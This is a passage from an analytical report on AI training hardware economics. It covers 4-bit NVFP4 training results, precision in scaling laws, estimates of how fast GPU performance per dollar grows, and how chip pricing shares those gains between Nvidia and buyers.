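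On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model averaged about three points lower on coding and two points higher on multilingual tasks. Nvidia suspects noise in the coding result, which is plausible because the differences go both ways. But if the tests are that noisy, they can't rule out a small loss of ability.

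Nvidia's researchers closed most or all of the gap in loss with an 8-bit baseline by finishing the run at higher precision. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training matched the baseline's loss. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the total computation in BF16.

This experiment tested accuracy but not speed because it simulated 4-bit rounding around 16-bit multiplications, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains. Nvidia used real 4-bit arithmetic for its Nemotron 3 models. The loss gap to BF16 was under 1% for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and under 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion, which suggests that larger models may tolerate the format better.

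Nvidia then used NVFP4 for two much larger mixture-of-experts models. The one in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion per token and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network, the attention projections, the embeddings and a few other parts in BF16, and used 8 bits for one type of layer because 4-bit rounding had turned too many of its values into zero. By the end of training, 7% of the gradient values were exactly zero. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and the number returned to normal after training switched back to BF16.

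The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, with a similar list of layers at higher precision. A second full run at 16 bits would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the original run. The average gap was below 0.4%. For the first two copies, the gap was slightly larger at the end of the test than at the start, so a full BF16 run might have shown a larger one. The third copy ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so this is weak evidence about precision.

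Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia tried to save time by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16. Returning to 32-bit sums fixed it. The second, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, so 4-bit multiplication was probably not sustaining it, although damage from earlier in the run is hard to rule out. Nvidia restarted from an earlier checkpoint and shortened the run.

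*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, compared the competing 4-bit methods and combined the best parts of each. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the combined method cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 points on a 30-billion-parameter one. With every layer at 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Short tests therefore call for caution, including the one in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), where a new correction reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% on a 1.3-billion-parameter model after 60 billion tokens.

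| Test | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 8-bit | about 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% | 16-bit |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 4-bit | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5% | 8-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | 16-bit |
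| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | 16-bit |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 4-bit | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | 16-bit continuations |

Most of these 4-bit results come wholly or partly from Nvidia, which sells the chips. They show that 4-bit training can work at scale, but not how much money it saves. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a measured speedup of only about 20% from training a small model in NVFP4 instead of BF16, even though Blackwell's 4-bit peak is four to six times its 16-bit peak. Only the multiplications in supported linear layers used 4-bit inputs. The developers also switched back to BF16 after 4.5 of 6 trillion tokens, which reduces the speedup over the whole run to about 14%. Larger models spend more of their time on big multiplications and may gain more.

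### A scaling law with precision in it

*Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*. Kumar and colleagues were the first to work out a formal version that includes the training precision *P*, in bits. They proposed that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model:

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, where N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

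A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to losing bits. The bracket is cubed because the parameters, the activations and the attention calculation each contribute one factor. At high precision the bracket is close to 1, so the effective number of parameters is close to the actual number. As *P* falls, the effective number drops, slowly at first and then quickly.

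For the cost of training they used C = (6/16) × N × D × P. This is the usual six FLOP per parameter and token, with each operation charged in proportion to its bits. Substituting N_eff for N gives

N_eff × D = (16/6) × C × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ ÷ P

The best precision P maximizes the last factor, (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ ÷ P. The budget C only multiplies this factor, so the best precision is the same for large and small budgets. Kumar and colleagues estimate it at about 7 to 8 bits. By their estimate, 16-bit training wastes bits, while training below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

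A value of γ = 4, chosen here because it reproduces both of those results, shows how the trade-off works:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Value of the same budget, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.52 |

On these numbers, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles throughput but is worth only 37% more compute. Going from 8 to 4 bits doubles throughput again but loses most of that 37% gain.

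Kumar and colleagues based the formula on small experiments. They trained 465 models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, on at most 26 billion tokens each, and checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to integer formats and rounded values only in the forward pass. They also note that halving the bits usually gives less than twice the speed in practice, and that the best precision rises with the amount of data for a model of fixed size.

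Later researchers kept the idea of an effective parameter count but changed the numbers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large deviations from the original formula at low precision and replaces it with one that has separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size. It also predicts that, at low precision, adding data eventually makes a model worse. *QuEST* (2025) uses a better rounding method and finds that the best precision is around 4 bits, with 4 slightly ahead of 3. *Quartet* (2025) gives the forward and backward passes separate precisions and identifies combinations of model size and data for which 4-bit training is the best choice.

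The figure of 7 to 8 bits therefore reflects the methods of 2024 more than any fixed property of neural networks. The broader claim, that using fewer bits worsens a model by a predictable amount, has held up better, though its exact form is still unsettled. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) points out that the formulas were all fitted to data, with no theory to determine whether low precision effectively shrinks the model or adds a separate error. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, where rounding happens affects how fast the error falls as compute grows. If this also holds for large language models, the number of 4-bit operations equivalent to one 16-bit operation changes with the size of the run.

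### The gain from a faster format, worked through

Consider a new format with half the bits of the old one. The inputs here are illustrative. The chip's peak is twice as high, training runs 1.6 times as fast, and the model needs 5% more tokens to reach the same loss. The real gain is

1.6 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.52

A run that used to take $80 million worth of chips now takes about $52.5 million worth. Among the five factors that link a budget to effective compute, peak throughput per dollar doubles, utilisation (measured against the new peak) falls to 80% of its old value, and algorithmic efficiency falls to 95%.

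A measured speedup of 1.6 would result if three-quarters of the time in each training step went to arithmetic that doubled in speed and the rest stayed the same. Converting numbers into the new format also takes time, so the required share is a little higher.

The 5% is optimistic for 4-bit training. In Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats, closing a loss gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, 5% more tokens makes up for a gap of only about 0.15%, and a gap of 1% would reduce the real gain from 1.52 to about 1.18. The rate comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and would differ in other training runs, but it shows that making up for a 1% loss gap can take far more than 1% extra compute.

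Finishing the run in the old format may be cheaper than adding tokens. If the last 18% runs at the old speed and this closes the gap completely, the gain is 1 ÷ (0.82 ÷ 1.6 + 0.18), or about 1.44.

### Three ways of counting

Analysts can count an operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, count only what a chip does at a fixed precision such as 16 bits, or multiply operations by their bits. The rules give very different answers for the same hardware, here at peak throughput:

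| Rule | H100 at 8 bits to GB300 at 4 bits | GB300, from 16 to 4 bits | Illustrative format (real gain about 1.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP at any precision | 7.6× | 6× | 2× |
| FLOP at 16 bits | 2.5× | 1× | 1× |
| Bit-operations | 3.8× | 1.5× | 1× |

Raw FLOP overstate the gain whenever the comparison moves to a lower-precision format. They are still the natural unit for the size of a training run, because the number of operations a model requires does not depend on the format. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, and it would have taken the same number at 16 bits. When runs are measured in FLOP, any harm from lower precision has to be counted as lower algorithmic efficiency, and a forecaster who leaves it out will overestimate effective compute.

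Counting at a fixed precision avoids this error but leaves out the gains from narrower formats that developers use. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year and treated narrower formats and Tensor Cores as additional improvements. That trend understates the gains for a developer who moved from 16 to 8 bits, and does so by more when a designer gives more of the chip to narrow formats, as Nvidia did with Rubin.

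Epoch AI compares chips rated at different precisions by counting bit-operations, which values each operation in proportion to its number of bits. In the illustrative case this cancels the whole gain, since the new chip does twice as many operations at half the width. It also overrates old chips by counting the extra bits of wide formats that training does not need. In the scaling law of Kumar and colleagues, compute is also proportional to the number of bits, but the value of a bit-operation depends on the precision. With γ = 4, a bit-operation is worth 37% more at 8 bits than at 16. By the same calculation, one at 2 bits is worth only about half as much as one at 16, so counting bit-operations would overstate the value of very narrow formats.

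The most useful figure for a buyer is the cost of reaching the same loss in each format. Measuring it requires two training runs that differ only in precision, with the price and speed of both recorded. Nvidia's large 4-bit experiments measured the loss carefully, but a buyer would also need the speed of those runs to calculate the saving.

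## How fast has peak performance per dollar grown?

Peak throughput per dollar of purchase price has grown by roughly 30% to 50% a year, so it doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years. Published estimates differ mainly because they cover different chips, number formats, prices and years.

### The main estimates

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in a study for Epoch AI, merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted an exponential trend to 32-bit operations per second per dollar and found a doubling time of 2.46 years. A doubling time of *T* years means yearly growth of 2^(1/T) − 1, or 33% here.

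Performance per dollar grew faster, at 40% a year, among the 26 GPUs on the list that machine-learning researchers had commonly used. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that this was partly because laboratories had started buying more expensive cards. Among the GPUs with the best value in each month, it grew by only 26% a year. For the 91 GPUs with available prices and 16-bit speeds, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 35% a year, but the 95% interval of 21% to 51% is too wide to distinguish this from the 32-bit trend.

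*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a later estimate from Epoch AI for leading data-centre hardware. Epoch AI priced each GPU at one-eighth of the cost of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They found growth per dollar of 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits. Throughput itself grew much faster, but launch prices also rose, by 14.8% a year. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives nearly the same answer as their direct estimate for 16 bits:

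1.623 (throughput) ÷ 1.148 (price) ≈ 1.41

Among each year's top-performing GPUs, 16-bit throughput grew by 68.7% a year and prices by 22.7%, so throughput per dollar grew by about 38% a year. Throughput per chip grew faster than for the whole range, but rising prices left the gain per dollar slightly smaller.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard has its newest estimate, 49% growth a year, based on how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023.

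| Estimate | Sample | Years | Precision | Price basis | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Per GPU, from two older datasets | 33% (29% to 36%) |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre hardware | To 2024 | 16-bit and 32-bit | Server price per GPU, adjusted for inflation | About 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | About two-thirds of 102 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Launch price, not adjusted | 40.8% |
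| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | About two-thirds of 102 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | Launch price, not adjusted | 31.3% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top GPUs | Each year's fastest Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Launch price, not adjusted | About 38% |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 accelerators | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | Estimated purchase price, adjusted for inflation | 49% (36% to 66%) |

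The interval is 95% in the first row and 90% in the last. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of their GPUs because they could not find reliable prices for them.

Epoch AI changed its method between the table's older estimate of about 30% a year and its newer one of 49%, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. The newer estimate covers different chips, weights them by spending and uses a different measure of performance.

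Del Sozzo and colleagues report that 32-bit throughput grew by 51% a year in their sample of Nvidia data-centre GPUs and by 28% a year in Epoch AI's broader sample. Throughput per dollar grew at nearly the same rate in both, by 31% and 30% a year, because the prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose enough to offset nearly all of their faster growth in speed.

Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found that the price of a given amount of computing speed fell by about 24% a year, which means speed per dollar rose by about 32% a year (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32). But their separate trends, a 23% yearly rise in speed and a 1% yearly fall in price, imply a yearly rise of only 24% in speed per dollar. Their analysis mixes gaming and data-centre cards and leaves out Tensor Cores, so it is weak evidence about the chips that frontier companies buy.

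### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (bit-operations per second × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 accelerators: seven from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending, so a chip that offers excellent value but sells in small numbers barely affects it.

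Epoch AI uses one representative price for each chip and lowers it over time only for the H100 and H200, which it treats as one product. The prices cover the card or module but not the rest of the server. For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper relative to Nvidia's. It then converts spending to late-2025 dollars with the consumer price index, so a chip's score rises slightly if its price in ordinary dollars stays the same while other prices rise. The GB200's score, for example, rises from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year for this reason.

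The scores are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, which counts as 1. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 took 53% of spending and scored 2.33, the GB200 took 26% and scored 1.76, and the other chips took 21% and averaged 3.01. The average for the quarter was therefore

0.53 × 2.33 + 0.26 × 1.76 + 0.21 × 3.01 ≈ 2.32

Applying the same calculation to every quarter in Epoch AI's data gives the full series:

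| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0% | 0.94 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
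| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year. Buyers were spending much more, but mostly on the same hardware. The H100 and H200 accounted for 86% of spending at the end of 2023, and their performance per dollar improved only as their prices slowly fell. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip made for China under US export controls, also lowered the average. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of spending in the second half of 2024.

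Performance per dollar grew at a rate of roughly 2x per year after Blackwell chips entered the data in the last quarter of 2024. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which averaged only 23% more than those bought in 2023. The series covers only one change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, so the 49% figure averages a long plateau with the rapid growth that followed.

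Nvidia's chips account for most of this growth. The fitted rate is 48% with only the A100, the H100 and H200, the H20, the GB200 and the GB300. Google's and Amazon's chips raise the average in each quarter but hardly change its growth rate. Leaving out only the H20 gives a rate of 51%.

### Why the endpoints give 40%

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose from 0.917 to 2.325, a factor of 2.54. Those quarters are 2.75 years apart, so the growth rate is

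2.54^(1/2.75) − 1 ≈ 40% a year

Epoch AI instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all 12 values. The line rises from 0.71 to 2.14, a factor of 3, or 49% a year. The first actual value is 29% above the line and the last is only 9% above it, so a calculation from the endpoints shows less growth.

The starting value was high because of an unusual mix of purchases. Chips in Epoch AI's "other" category, which includes most of Google's TPUs, took 31% of spending in that quarter and had a value of 1.28. H100 purchases then more than doubled, and the average fell to 0.87 in the second quarter. Starting the calculation in the second quarter gives 48% a year, almost the same as the fitted rate.

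The 40% figure therefore depends heavily on a quarter in which buyers spent only $3.8 billion. The straight-line fit is less sensitive to any single quarter, but it assumes steady growth, and performance per dollar rose in one burst. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the 12 quarters. It reflects how unevenly they fit the trend, but not errors in the prices or the choice of performance rating, which matters a great deal for the GB300.

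### The GB300's lead depends on 4-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI counts bit-operations using *Total Processing Performance* (TPP), a measure from US export controls. When a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the controls use the highest value, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain.

For most chips, the number format doesn't change the rating in bit-operations per second. The GB200 reaches 40,000 trillion at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The GB300 matches it at 16 and 8 bits, but its extra 4-bit throughput raises its rating to 60,000 trillion.

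Epoch AI's series must use the 4-bit rating, because only that rating implies a GB300 price within Epoch AI's estimated range of $38,000 to $49,000. An H100 at $26,000 provides about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, so a score of 2.33 means about 1.42 × 10¹². At that level, the 4-bit rating implies a GB300 price of about $42,000, while the 8-bit or 16-bit rating implies about $28,000.

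At 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's score is two-thirds as high, and the ranking changes:

| Chip | Score at its highest rating | Score at 8 or 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits gets about 12% less peak throughput per dollar from a GB300 than from a GB200. The GB300 has 50% more memory, which may justify its higher price, but peak throughput does not measure memory.

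A comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues has the same problem. They calculate that the B300, the version of the GB300's GPU for ordinary servers, offers 2.57 times the TPP per dollar of the H200. Using the B300's 8-bit rating reduces that ratio to about 1.65.

With the lower GB300 score, Epoch AI's series reaches 1.79, 1.91 and 1.91 in the last three quarters instead of 1.96, 2.27 and 2.32. Growth stops at the end of 2025 because more money was going to the GB300, which was no better value than the GB200 at these precisions. The fitted growth rate falls from 49% to 40% a year, the rate between the endpoints from 40% to 31%, and the gain from 2024 to 2025 from 91% to 68%.

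Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the series, counts total computing power in 8-bit operations because major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training. The GB200 and GB300 are equally fast on that measure. There is a strong case for measuring performance per dollar the same way, since 4-bit training still brings much smaller gains than the data sheets suggest. The 40% rate is a better guide to what buyers gained for training than the 49% rate, which counts the GB300's extra 4-bit speed in full.

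### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has about 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the rate fitted to 2023–2025. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two calculations cover different periods. Both use the GB300's 4-bit rating.

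The choice of precision greatly changes the result. For the P100, the table uses a 16-bit peak of 19 trillion operations per second, which Del Sozzo and colleagues quote from Nvidia and which is consistent with Epoch AI's factor of 200. The price ratio is 5.5 in every row.

| Measure | GB300's speed relative to P100 | Performance per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, without Tensor Cores | 8× | 1.5× | 5% |
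| 16-bit | 132× | 24× | 42% |
| Bit-operations, highest rating | about 200× | 37× | 49% |
| Raw operations, 16-bit to 4-bit | 789× | 144× | 74% |

The top row uses Epoch AI's figure of 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second for Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's GPU. Nvidia has focused mostly on narrower formats and matrix units, so this measure misses almost all of the gain for AI training. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit throughput, though it notes that modern training typically uses faster, less precise formats. The bottom row overstates the gain because it counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

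The gain also varied between generations. On Epoch AI's scale, the P100 scored about 0.06. The A100 scored 0.63 at its early-2023 price, ten times as high, and much of that increase came from Tensor Cores. The H100 scored 0.80 in the same quarter, only 27% more than the A100, because its 16-bit throughput was 3.2 times as high but its estimated price was about 2.5 times as high. The GB200 started at 1.72, more than twice the H100's starting score.

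The step from the A100 to the H100 is small partly because it compares a new chip with one that had been on sale for almost three years. If the A100 cost more when it was new, the step between the two launches was larger. Still, it is hard to defend using a single growth rate to predict the next generation. A forecast of 40% a year would have overestimated the H100's performance per dollar at first and underestimated the GB200's.

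### Other reasons the estimates differ

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted every GPU model once, so a card that few people bought influenced the trend as much as a bestseller. Their trend reflects the chips on offer, whereas Epoch AI's newest series reflects the chips customers bought. The newest series can rise without any new hardware if buyers shift towards better-value chips that were already available. It also reacts later to new chips, which affect the average only once customers receive them in large numbers. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's warning about changes in what laboratories buy therefore applies more strongly to the newest series than to their own.

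Del Sozzo and colleagues defend their narrower sample by arguing that most AI developers use Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That is a good reason to prefer their sample here, although it leaves out TPUs and Trainium. Their growth rates are higher partly because they put Tensor Cores and ordinary arithmetic in a single trend.

Adjusting for inflation raises the measured growth in performance per dollar because it makes older chips more expensive in today's dollars. In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar grows 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, adjusting for it would raise their estimate from 40.8% to about 44%.

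The growth rate also depends on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data uses consumer prices because they show what else the money could have bought. An index of prices within the data industry instead measures how chips improved relative to other things the industry buys or sells, so growth rates based on the two indexes are not strictly comparable.

Nvidia doesn't usually publish a retail price for its top GPUs, and large customers negotiate, so a "launch price" is often an estimate. Epoch AI puts the price of a single A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023, but the eight-GPU server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. For the GB200, the estimates are $33,000 to $42,000 for the chip and $44,000 to $49,000 for its share of a rack.

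| Price used | A100 | GB200 | Growth in 16-bit throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | about $12,000 | about $37,000 | 24% a year |
| Server or rack, per GPU | about $25,000 | about $46,500 | 38% a year |

These rates cover the four and a half years from mid-2020, when the A100 shipped, to late 2024, and are not adjusted for inflation. The server calculation gives faster growth mainly because it starts from a high list price, while the chip calculation starts from what buyers paid two or three years later. Neither cleanly measures the change from one launch to the next. The two rates differ by 14 percentage points, which is more than most published estimates differ from each other.

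Even the recent prices are uncertain. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, about 18% more than the 2.54 million in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations, including that its Blackwell prices are slightly too high. If lower prices explained the whole gap, the GB200's score would be nearly 2.1 instead of 1.76. Epoch AI's Hopper prices may also be too high, since Nvidia's round figures imply an average of $25,000. In that case, the gain from Hopper to Blackwell would rise by less than the GB200's score.

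The estimated growth rate depends on which years the trend covers. Trends that start before 2017 include the jump in 16-bit throughput from Tensor Cores. A trend that starts in 2023 leaves out that jump and the small step from the A100 to the H100, but includes the whole transition to Blackwell. In Epoch AI's series, the growth rate between the endpoints would be about 8% a year if the series stopped in the third quarter of 2024, and 91% if it started there.

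### The range that fits the evidence

The evidence best supports growth of about 40% a year in 16-bit peak throughput per dollar, including Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 40.8% before adjusting for inflation, and the P100-to-GB300 comparison gives 42% after adjusting for it. Epoch AI's series gives 40% whether it uses the GB300's 8-bit or 16-bit rating. These results support one another less than their closeness suggests, because they rely on many of the same Nvidia chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI.

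Growth of about 30% a year fits the broader samples and the estimates based on 32-bit arithmetic. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought doubling times below two years or above three were implausible, which limits growth to between 26% and 41% a year. Counting the GB300's 4-bit throughput can raise the figure to almost 50%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also get 49.7% at 16 bits if they count sparsity, but ordinary training runs don't benefit from sparsity.

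There is no good evidence yet that growth has permanently sped up. The newer estimates are higher mostly because they focus on data-centre chips and matrix arithmetic, and the exceptional growth of 2025 came from a single new generation of chips. With a fixed budget, a developer could buy 3.7 times as much peak throughput after five years at 30% annual growth, 5.4 times as much at 40%, and 7.6 times as much at 50%.

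## Who keeps the gain, the buyer or the seller?

Peak throughput per dollar of chip price has grown by about 40% a year, but developers pay for more than chips, and their suppliers decide how much of each improvement to pass on. At mid-2026 ownership costs, a GB200 provides about 1.6 times as much peak 16-bit throughput per dollar as an H100, although it is 2.5 times as fast. Some renters have done much worse. Between October 2025 and March 2026, H100 rents rose enough that a dollar bought 28% less time on the same chip.

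### What a chip-hour costs its owner

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates this cost for a typical *hyperscaler*, one of the largest cloud companies. Patel and Nishball work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. They put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000 and a 72-GPU GB200 rack at $3.1 million. Networking, storage and other items raise the totals to about $250,000 and $3.9 million. The table divides these totals by the number of GPUs and spreads them over four years of continuous use, or 35,040 hours.

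| Cost per GPU | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Server or rack | $23,750 | $43,100 |
| Network, storage and other items | $7,500 | $11,100 |
| Total | $31,250 | $54,200 |
| Total per hour over four years | $0.89 | $1.55 |

The server cost per H100 here is lower than the $26,000 Epoch AI gives for the chip alone, so the estimates aren't fully consistent. Hyperscalers may also get better prices than other buyers.

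The owner also pays for electricity, space in a data centre, repairs and financing. Patel and Nishball use a total cost of $1.42 an hour for the H100, which leaves 53 cents for these items if the chip lasts four years. Electricity is the smaller part. Their energy figures for training GPT-3, which cover the whole cluster and the data centre's overhead, imply about 1.8 kilowatts per H100. At the US industrial average of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 16 cents an hour.

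*How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a page by the investment firm Wing VC, also finds that equipment accounts for most of the cost. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity costs less than a fifth as much as a rack. But Wing VC puts the deployed rack at $5.68 million, almost 50% more than Patel and Nishball's figure for a GB200 rack. Over five years, that is $1.80 per GPU-hour if the GPUs are always busy and $2.25 if they are busy 80% of the time.

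Running costs differ less between the H100 and the GB200 than equipment costs do, so Patel and Nishball put the GB200's total cost of ownership at about 1.6 times the H100's. The ratio was still 1.6 a year later. For July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* gives hyperscaler costs of $1.17 an hour for the H100, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives $3.57 for Vera Rubin and slightly different figures for the GB200 and GB300.

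| Chip | Ownership cost per hour | Cost (H100 = 1) | Peak 16-bit throughput per dollar (H100 = 1) | Peak 8-bit throughput per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | $1.86 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GB300 | $2.31 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Vera Rubin | $3.57 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

A developer training at 16 bits gets about 17% less peak throughput per dollar from Vera Rubin than from a GB200, but one training at 8 bits gets about 80% more. Vera Rubin's cost is an estimate for a system that was still at an early stage, so these ratios could change noticeably.

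### How a seller absorbs part of the gain

A buyer's gain from a new generation is the speedup divided by the increase in cost. For the GB200 that is 2.5 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.6, so the higher cost cancels roughly half of the speedup on a log scale. Nvidia doesn't keep all of the extra cost as profit, because the GB200's second large die, additional memory and more complicated rack make it more expensive to build.

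Nvidia has unusual power over its prices. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story, puts the company's gross margin at 75%. Of every $100 in sales, $25 goes to production costs. The other $75 covers chip design and other expenses, with any remainder as profit.

Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $10,000 and sells it for $40,000, a margin of 75%. Its next chip is twice as fast and costs $15,000 to make.

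| Price of the new chip | Nvidia's margin | Buyer's gain in throughput per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50% | 2.7× |
| $60,000 | 75% | 1.3× |
| $80,000 | 81% | none |

At $80,000, the buyer would do just as well with the old chip. Nvidia could charge that much only if rivals offered nothing better and customers still wanted the new chip. A steady margin of 75% makes every generation expensive, but it doesn't by itself slow the growth of throughput per dollar. Growth slows when the margin rises or when each chip costs more to make. Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% would halve the price of an unchanged chip, raising throughput per dollar by about as much as two years of growth at 40% a year.

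Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, worked out how much room Nvidia had to charge more for Vera Rubin. They started with *neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. A neocloud would need at least $4.92 per GPU-hour on a five-year contract to earn the 15.6% yearly return of a typical GB300 project. That is the lowest rent at which it would buy the system. The highest is the rent at which a customer would get no more arithmetic per dollar than from a GB300:

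$0.70 (GB300 rent per thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second) × 17.5 (Vera Rubin's 8-bit rate) = $12.25 an hour

The gap suggests Nvidia was leaving a lot of money to its customers. Nishball and colleagues think it could raise server prices by about 40% and renters would still get a better deal than on a GB300. They suggest Nvidia held back because it feared antitrust action and didn't want to push customers towards other chips.

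Their upper limit applies only to work that can use 8-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, Vera Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB300, so a customer paying $3.50 an hour for a GB300 would pay no more than $5.60 for Vera Rubin. That is only 14% above the lowest workable rent, so Nvidia has far less room to raise prices for customers who still train at 16 bits.

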